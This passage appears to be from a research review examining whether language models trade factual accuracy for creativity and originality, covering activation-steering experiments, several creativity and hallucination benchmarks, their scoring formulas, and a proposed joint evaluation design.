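A positive α pushes the model towards creativity and a negative one pushes it away. The table shows accuracy on TriviaQA and the surprise score for stories, which measures how much the meaning shifts between sentences.

| α | Llama: accuracy | Llama: surprise | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
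| −1.5 | 50.2% | 0.036 | 48.0% | 0.062 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +1.5 | 47.1% | 0.049 | 38.3% | 0.077 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

The results at the two ends of the table are consistent with a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. Accuracy was 10.2 percentage points lower in Llama and 16.2 lower in Qwen with the strongest push towards creativity than with the strongest push away from it, while surprise was higher in both models.

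The results in between fit less well. At −1.5, Llama's stories were the least surprising, but its accuracy was the same as without steering. At +1 and +1.5, Qwen lost about seven points of accuracy and its stories became slightly less surprising. Even at +2, Qwen's stories were only 5% more surprising, while its accuracy fell by 11.2 points. Steering in this direction lowered accuracy more reliably than it made stories more surprising.

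### Do the creativity and hallucination directions match?

To get a hallucination direction, the researchers asked each model 500 TriviaQA questions and compared its average activity for wrong and right answers. They then measured the angle between this direction and the creativity direction by its cosine:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.74 in Qwen (an angle of about 42 degrees) and 0.69 in Llama (about 46 degrees).

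As a control, Glazer and colleagues used the direction given by the difference between positive and negative film reviews. In Llama, it was nearly unrelated to either creativity (cosine −0.07) or hallucination (−0.13). In Qwen, the cosines were −0.46 and −0.39. Glazer and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the main result is specific to creativity and hallucination, but the minus sign depends only on the order of subtraction, and reversing that order would turn −0.46 into +0.46. A supposedly unrelated direction can therefore line up quite closely with creativity in Qwen, which makes 0.74 less remarkable than it would be if the control were near zero.

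Sentiment itself does not explain the match. Removing the part of each Qwen direction that lies along the sentiment direction leaves a cosine of

$$\frac{0.74-(-0.46)(-0.39)}{\sqrt{(1-0.46^2)(1-0.39^2)}}\approx 0.69$$

The hallucination direction may still partly represent unfamiliar subjects or low confidence, because the right and wrong answers came from different questions, and models tend to fail on harder or more obscure ones. A prompt that rules out the obvious plot might put a model in a similar state without making it more likely to invent facts.

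### Does the direction mean "avoid the obvious answer"?

The direction may simply represent avoiding the obvious, since the creative version of the story prompts told the model to reject the first plot that came to mind. Avoiding the obvious would help with stories but hurt on trivia, where the obvious answer is often right.

Two further tests reward a model for rejecting its first association. One asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, and the other asks for unrelated words. Steering Llama towards creativity raised its score on the first from 19.3 to 28.6. Steering Qwen towards factual accuracy lowered its score on the second from 68.1 to 60.7. Glazer and colleagues see these results as evidence that the link extends beyond stories, but an "avoid the obvious" direction would also produce them.

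The answers that changed when the researchers replaced single components are more mixed. The unmodified model missed the obvious answer to the *Star Wars* question, Jabba the Hutt. But when asked which character Ralph Fiennes played in *Schindler's List*, the unmodified Qwen gave the obvious but wrong name, Oskar Schindler, and the altered model correctly gave Amon Göth.

Some of the corrections changed only the form of the answer. When asked in which decade the New Model Army was created, Qwen answered "1645" before it was altered, which is the right year but counts as wrong. The altered model answered "1640s". Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from answering in the form the question requires.

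Questions with a popular but false answer, like those in TruthfulQA, could distinguish between the two interpretations. If the direction represents avoiding the obvious, steering towards creativity should make the model more accurate on these questions and less accurate on ordinary trivia. If it represents making things up, the model should become less accurate on both.

### Is the trade-off built into language models?

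Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is built into how current models represent and generate text. Their evidence comes from two models of similar size, both far smaller than today's leading systems, and from answers a few words long. They acknowledge that larger models and longer texts might behave differently. Exact-match scoring also cannot show whether a model that lost accuracy made up more answers or declined to answer more often.

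Even if the two abilities share a direction, a model need not use it equally for every task. In the steering experiment, the researchers pushed the model towards creativity while it answered trivia questions, which a user would have no reason to do. Steering Llama by +2 for stories and −2 for trivia would give it the highest score in the table on both. Glazer and colleagues suggest that future models could keep creative and factual modes separate.

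That solution works less well when one text needs both originality and accuracy. A speech about the Moon landing should have fresh images and correct dates, sometimes in the same sentence, so a model would have to change modes from one phrase to the next. Factual-nucleus sampling is a rough attempt at this, using a simple rule based on position in the sentence.

### Creative text and copied text

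None of these experiments compared the model's output with its training data, so they are only indirect evidence on whether avoiding memorised text causes hallucination. How surprising a story is doesn't show whether it was memorised, because a model can reproduce a surprising story from its training data or write a predictable one in new wording. Trivia answers are even less informative, because an answer such as "Jabba the Hutt" is the same whether or not the model remembers a particular sentence about him.

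Temperature is also a poor proxy for copying. Aerni and colleagues found that lowering it barely changed how much existing text models reproduced. Lowering it can still change which date a model gives when several dates have similar probabilities.

Merullo and colleagues' weight edit removed memorised text but also lowered closed-book accuracy, while Glazer and colleagues raised it by replacing some creativity-linked components. These results give a reason to suspect a connection, but the two studies used different models and interventions, and Glazer and colleagues did not check whether their altered models copied more. They could find out by repeating the experiment on a model with public training data, such as OLMo, and counting both copied passages and false claims in the same texts.

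For now, better evidence about copying comes from Chen and colleagues' version of Tulu, in which copying can be allowed or forbidden. Forbidding it barely changed the model's scores on knowledge and reasoning tests.

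## How do evaluations score accuracy and originality together?

Many of the experiments described so far measure copying in one set of outputs and accuracy in another. For example, ParaPO and CoTaEval pair tests of copying with separate factual questions, and Glazer and colleagues scored creativity on stories and accuracy on trivia. Separate tests can show how each ability changes, but not whether the sentences that became more original are the ones that became false.

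Evaluations that try to score accuracy and originality together may report separate scores for the same model, combine them into one number, or sort a model's inventions into useful and useless ones. Several of them measure "quality" instead of accuracy, and a text can be high-quality by their definition without being true.

### Quality, novelty and diversity

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models released between December 2023 and April 2025 on eight existing tasks from creative writing, logical reasoning (coding and mathematics) and divergent thinking, such as listing unusual uses for a bottle. Each of the benchmark's 17 measures counts towards a score for quality, novelty or diversity. Quality is how well an answer does what the task requires, novelty is how far it departs from existing or common answers, and diversity is how much a model's answers vary.

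The measures use different scales, so the researchers first convert each one to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\hat S=\frac{S-\text{lowest possible score}}{\text{highest possible score}-\text{lowest possible score}}$$

One evaluation rescales its scores to run from 0 to 1, so a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.75. It then averages the measures within each task, the tasks within each dimension, and finally the three dimensions to get an overall score.

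| Model | Quality | Novelty | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.749 | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.695 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.618 | 0.582 | 0.732 | 0.641 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.526 | 0.490 | 0.632 | 0.549 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.405 | 0.340 | 0.640 | 0.462 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.352 | 0.440 | 0.553 | 0.448 |

The last two models have almost the same overall score, but OLMo gives more varied answers and Mistral gives more unusual ones. The average does not show this difference, and Hou and colleagues recommend using the separate scores that suit the purpose.

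Quality here includes whether code runs and completes its task, whether a mathematical solution is correct, how much detail an answer contains and how well a story ends. None of these measures checks whether claims about people, places or events are true. One task is to describe what would happen if humans lost the ability to sleep, and an answer could gain marks for detail by including invented medical statistics.

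Models that did well on one measure of quality or diversity usually did well on the others. Measures of novelty often correlated weakly or negatively with other measures, including other measures of novelty. For example, the correlation between surprise in short stories and unusual techniques in code was −0.25. Hou and colleagues explain that novelty is always relative to something, and each task uses a different reference, such as web text, human solutions or common associations.

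The paper acknowledges that nonsense would also get a perfect score on the coding measure, because it uses none of the techniques in the human solutions. The mathematics task avoids this problem by counting a solution as novel only if it is correct. Some of the negative correlations may come from counting failures as novelty, so they are poor evidence that originality makes models less accurate.

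### Copying a plot without copying its words

In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) compared models' copying from books with their knowledge of those books. To test literal copying, they gave models 200 words from a copyrighted novel and compared the continuation with the novel's next 50 words. A continuation counted as copied if its Rouge-L score was above 0.8.

They also asked for original stories that began with an event from a well-known novel. GPT-4 had listed 20 important events from a human-written summary of each book, and a smaller model checked which of them appeared in the new story. A story counted as copying events if it contained more than five of the 20, and as copying characters if it reused more than three names that were not in the prompt.

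The models also answered 589 short questions about the novels. The fact-recall score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely their answers matched the correct ones. The other columns show percentages.

| Model | Literal copying | Copied events | Copied characters | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B with the MemFree filter | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 | 40.0 |
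| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 41.9 |

Larger models generally copied more and recalled more facts, but size could explain both. GPT-4 Turbo recalled slightly more facts than Llama 3 70B and copied far less, so a model can recall a book's facts well without reproducing its wording.

MemFree removed nearly all the literal copying without changing fact recall, but the correct answers average fewer than three words, so the filter had little to block in them. Instruction tuning reduced both copying and fact recall, though some of the drop in recall could reflect refusals rather than false answers.

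MemFree barely changed the copying of events and characters. A story can therefore retell someone else's plot and still score well for originality on n-gram measures, which detect only copied wording.

*CopyBench*'s factual questions are about what happens in the novels, not whether the new stories are accurate about the real world. If a new story gave Queen Victoria the wrong husband, the benchmark would not count the mistake.

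### How the formula can choose the winner

Combining accuracy and originality into one number requires deciding how far a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. Suppose system A scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.3 on originality, while system B scores 0.6 on both. The harmonic mean of two scores *a* and *b*, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), stays low if either score is low, so it ranks B (0.6) above A (0.45). A minimum-accuracy rule excludes any system below a set accuracy and ranks the rest by originality. With a minimum of 0.8, it excludes B and keeps A.

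| | Accuracy | Originality | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Accuracy of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Passes |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Fails |
| **Winner** | | | Tie | B | A |

If each system wrote a speech with 50 checkable claims, A would make 5 false claims and B would make 20, but B would still have the higher harmonic mean. A third system with an accuracy of 0.3 and an originality of 0.9 would make 35 false claims and get the same score as A, 0.45.

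A minimum-accuracy rule suits factual writing better, because readers don't usually accept errors in exchange for original wording. But the result depends on the minimum chosen. At 0.5, both systems would pass and B would win.

### Combining originality with quality

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, use the harmonic mean, but with quality in place of accuracy:

$$\text{novelty}=\frac{2\,o\,q}{o+q}$$

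Here *o* is the share of an output's n-grams that do not occur in the model's training data, and *q* is a quality rating from GPT-4o, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The score is calculated for each output and then averaged, so a model cannot score well by mixing excellent copied outputs with original nonsense, because either kind gets a score near zero.

The researchers had OLMo and Pythia models finish short stories, write single lines of poetry and solve practical problems with everyday objects. The table compares the models' results for runs of six words with those for the human-written examples from each dataset.

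| Task and writer | Originality | Quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry: human | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Poetry: OLMo 7B | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Poetry: OLMo 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Practical problems: human | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Practical problems: OLMo 7B | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Practical problems: OLMo 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The instruction-tuned model seems to write more novel poetry than people, but the measure may have counted the poets' own work as copying. More than half of the six-word runs in the human lines already occurred in the training data, a high share for runs that long, so some of the poems were probably in that data.

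As OLMo's temperature rose from 0.5 to 2, the combined score first increased because the wording became less familiar, then dropped because quality fell too far. Prompts that asked for more novel output tended to make it somewhat more original but slightly lower in quality. Instruction tuning improved both originality and quality on all three tasks, so a model does not always have to give up one for the other.

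The quality ratings cover things like coherence, grammar and following the instructions. For the practical problems, they also cover whether a solution would work, which is the closest any of the three tasks comes to measuring accuracy. A line of poetry that dated the first Moon landing to 1970 could still get full marks. The trade-off that Padmakumar and colleagues found at high temperatures is therefore between unfamiliar wording and competent writing, and has almost nothing to do with whether claims are true.

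### Balancing creativity and hallucination in each layer

*Shakespearean Sparks* (2025) measures factual accuracy but defines creativity narrowly. A model answers the same trivia question many times, and its creativity score depends on how many different correct answers it gives. If the question were "Who has walked on the Moon?", a model that correctly named six different astronauts across its answers would score higher on creativity than one that always named Neil Armstrong.

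The study reads off answers from each layer of a model, not only the last. Each layer gets a score for creativity, *C*, and one for hallucination, *H*. The study gives them equal weight, so on a common scale it ranks the layers by

$$0.5\,C-0.5\,H$$

A layer with a creativity score of 0.6 and a hallucination score of 0.4 would get a combined score of 0.10. A layer with scores of 0.4 and 0.1 would get 0.15 and rank higher.

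In tests on four Llama models, layers that gave a wider range of correct answers also tended to hallucinate more. The layer that best balanced the two tended to come earlier in the larger models.

This measure never gives a wrong answer credit for being unusual, unlike the coding measure in *CreativityPrism*. But like other measures of variety, it does not show whether the wording is original.

### "Intelligent" and "defective" hallucinations

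In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that some hallucinations are valuable and that evaluations should separate them from mistakes. Their benchmark, HIC-Bench, contains 100 open-ended tasks in ten scientific fields. Six models answered each task ten times, with each answer limited to 70 tokens.

Several language models rate every answer from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility and value, and the researchers average the ratings. An answer counts as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scores at least 4 for both originality and value and at least 3 for feasibility. It counts as "defective" if it contains factual errors, contradictions or serious violations of scientific principles and lacks innovation or practical use. Other answers are neutral. Language models make the first judgement, and human reviewers check the labels.

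An answer can meet the rule for intelligent hallucinations without being false. One answer that meets it proposes magnetic grids in roads that would let vehicles with superconducting plates hover. Under most definitions, this would not be a hallucination, because it suggests a future technology rather than presenting a false claim as fact.

The combined score uses the share of intelligent hallucinations, *I*, and the share of defective ones, *D*:

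$$\text{score}=w_1 I+w_2(1-D-I)$$

The two weights add up to 1. In the main results, Yang and colleagues set them to 0.6 and 0.4, which simplifies the formula to 0.4 + 0.2*I* − 0.4*D*, so one defective answer lowers the score as much as two intelligent ones raise it. For uses where accuracy matters most, they suggest weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The formula then becomes 0.9 − 0.8*I* − 0.9*D*, so a valuable and feasible new idea lowers the score almost as much as a defective answer.

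The table compares a prompt that demands factual accuracy with one that encourages innovation.

| Model | Intelligent: strict prompt | Intelligent: relaxed prompt | Defective: strict prompt | Defective: relaxed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6% | 71.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% | 22.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 18.6% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.2% | 6.3% | 8.7% | 4.5% |

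The relaxed prompt increased intelligent hallucinations and reduced defective ones in all six models. Yang and colleagues conclude that it may be possible to make models both more creative and more accurate. Other changes reduced both kinds of hallucination. For example, supplying GPT-4o with reference material lowered its intelligent hallucinations to 7.9% and its defective ones to 0.1%.

The drop in defective answers may not mean that the models made fewer factual errors. Speculative proposals contain fewer statements that judges can check. Judges may also have been more lenient towards mistakes in answers they found original, because an answer counts as defective only if it also lacks innovation or practical use.

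### Ideas that nobody can check yet

Current evidence may not show whether a new scientific idea is true or false. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Noise*, had models invent scientific concepts in three technical fields, producing 32,400 outputs. They used novelty and verifiability to separate "creative synthesis" from "groundless fabrication", and also collected 1,080 human judgements. Creative synthesis made up 4.7%.

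That share was stable across different models, fields, embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning) and ways of generating the concepts. The use of embeddings suggests that software helped sort the outputs into the two groups, so "creative synthesis" is partly a statistical label and does not mean that experts had confirmed the ideas.

The researchers tested whether models could come close to scientific concepts that appeared only after the models' training data ended. The models could do this in controlled settings where the task was to combine existing ideas. This test gives better evidence than a judge's opinion because later research had developed the concepts, but it works only for ideas that someone else eventually had.

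*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research assistants, recommends checking the evidence for such an idea, because novelty scores and ratings from model judges do not ensure that anyone can verify a claim. It suggests linking every claim to its sources and removing sources one at a time to see which ones the conclusion depends on. A proposal for hovering cars could then get credit as a new idea but lose marks for a false statement about superconductors.

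### Is unfamiliar wording creative?

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether unusual wording is a good sign of creativity. Twenty-six professional writers read short passages of fiction, half from *The New Yorker* and half by OLMo models. They judged whether marked expressions made sense, fitted the context and seemed original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. A smaller follow-up added passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

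For the quarter of expressions with the most unusual wording, about 91% of judgements were "not creative". GPT-5, for instance, described a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs", which was highly unusual but did not fit its context. Some expressions in ordinary words were judged creative, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here" from a human story. About a quarter of creative expressions had less unusual wording than average.

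Creative expressions were rare at every level, which puts the 91% figure in context. The writers found only about 7% of expressions original overall. The odds that they judged an expression creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty. N-gram novelty can therefore help a little when comparing many texts, but it is a poor way to judge a single phrase.

In OLMo's writing, more unusual wording was less likely to fit its context. For OLMo 2, the odds of a good fit fell by about 38% for each standard deviation increase in novelty. Saakyan and colleagues found no such pattern in the human stories. Training a model only to avoid familiar wording could therefore make its prose worse, even without introducing false claims.

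*GENIE* (2026) raises similar objections to existing scores for novelty, diversity and creativity. It found that they were either sensitive to small changes in wording or measured properties that only sometimes accompanied novelty. It proposes a measure based on particular features of a text.

### What counts as new, and who judges it?

Originality scores also depend on which reference text researchers search. If a model's training data is unpublished, they cannot tell whether a phrase missing from the reference text is also missing from the training data. Saakyan and colleagues therefore used OLMo, whose training data is public, for their main study.

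The choice of reference text may reverse a result. Lu and colleagues found that a form of preference tuning lowered models' Creativity Index, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues found that post-training made OLMo's wording more original. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest the findings could differ because they searched the model's own training data, while Lu and colleagues searched a large collection of web text. However, they had only one pair of models to compare, so the models themselves could also explain the difference.

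Hou and colleagues point out that newer models may have an advantage on measures that reward differences from existing text. For example, a model that repeated a phrase coined last month would seem original if the reference text was a year old.

Quality scores often depend on another language model's preferences. In *Beyond Memorization*, the model's ratings had correlations of 0.53 to 0.62 with human ratings, which leaves well over half of the variation unexplained. In *CreativityPrism*, Qwen2.5 72B was both the default judge and one of the models tested, and it scored highest among the open models small enough to run locally. This does not prove favouritism, because code tests and word counts also contributed to its score, and each judge had to agree with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. But that check used at most 88 examples per task, and Hou and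 colleagues acknowledge that the choice of judge could introduce bias.

Judges of accuracy can be too lenient as well. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) asks models to connect things through chains of facts, and a judge checks every link. The judge is instructed to accept a relationship that is plausible and could reasonably have occurred, even if the judge can't verify it directly. This keeps the judge from penalising obscure facts, but can also lead it to accept plausible fabrications.

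### Finding the factual claims in a story

Saakyan and colleagues chose fiction because, unlike journalism, it does not have to be factually accurate. That makes creativity easier to study on its own but leaves few real-world claims to check.

Some fiction contains more verifiable facts than other fiction. In interviews for *CRAFT* (2026), a study of AI tools for fiction writers, authors said that verifiable facts and dates anchor realistic stories. Some were careful to separate historical truth from invention, and others stressed getting a profession's terms right. A historical novel or a hospital drama could therefore be a useful test of accuracy.

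Software can already extract large numbers of claims from stories. *CSWBench* (2026), an evaluation of creative writing that mixes languages, used records of 36 stories containing 8,209 statements, about 228 per story. Human checkers found that 98.4% of the statements matched the story. These statements describe the story's own world, such as who is whose sister, so a test of hallucination would still have to identify which ones the text presents as true of the real world.

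A judge needs clear instructions to make that distinction. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) includes a prompt for checking continuations of a text. The prompt tells the judge to count clearly false, impossible or contradictory statements as hallucinations, but not odd events that are plausible in a story. Creative liberties and loosely supported details count as "possible hallucination", a middle category. But the prompt also tells the judge to treat the human continuation as the main source of truth, which could penalise a story that goes in a different but equally reasonable direction.

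### What would a joint test need?

None of these evaluations checks real-world claims, copying and literary quality in the same piece of creative prose, although there may be others that do. De Wynter and colleagues looked for copied passages and factual errors in the same texts, but they counted errors for each whole text and did not judge its literary merit. *TailorMind* (2026), which describes a system for generating social media posts, evaluates novelty and aesthetics in one part and checks for invented events, made-up quotations and other false claims in another, with instructions to distinguish creative expression from fabrication. The check for false claims gives only a yes or no, so a post with one false claim gets the same result as a post with ten.

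A joint test could work like this:

1. Choose tasks that need both facts and style, such as a commemorative speech or a historical story with a note on which parts are true.
2. Use a model with public training data, and have the same model write with copying allowed and with copying discouraged.
3. Mark every passage that matches the training data, and separate deliberate quotations from unwanted copying.
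4. List the claims that the text presents as true of the real world, and check each one against reliable sources.
5. Ask experienced writers to rate the prose without telling them which version they are reading.
6. Report the number of true and false claims in copied and original wording, alongside the ratings.

Counting true claims as well as false ones would show whether a model had avoided errors by becoming vague. The table shows how a checker might label four phrases from a speech about Apollo 11.

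| Phrase | Wording | Claim about the real world |
|---|---|---|
| "one giant leap for mankind", credited to Armstrong | Deliberate quotation | True |
| "Collins kept watch from orbit" | Original | True |
| "moondust that smelled of cinnamon" | Original | False (astronauts compared the smell to gunpowder) |
| "the Moon had waited long enough" | Original | None, because it is a figure of speech |

For fiction, the instructions would have to say which parts of the text a reader should be able to rely on.

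The test would also need a large sample of writing. Suppose 5% of claims are false when a model can copy, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 8% when copying is discouraged. They would need about 1,050 claims from each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual level of statistical significance. At 20 claims per speech, that is more than 50 speeches for each condition. The real number would be higher, because errors in the same speech often have a common cause. For example, a model that gets the date of the landing wrong may also get the astronauts' ages wrong.
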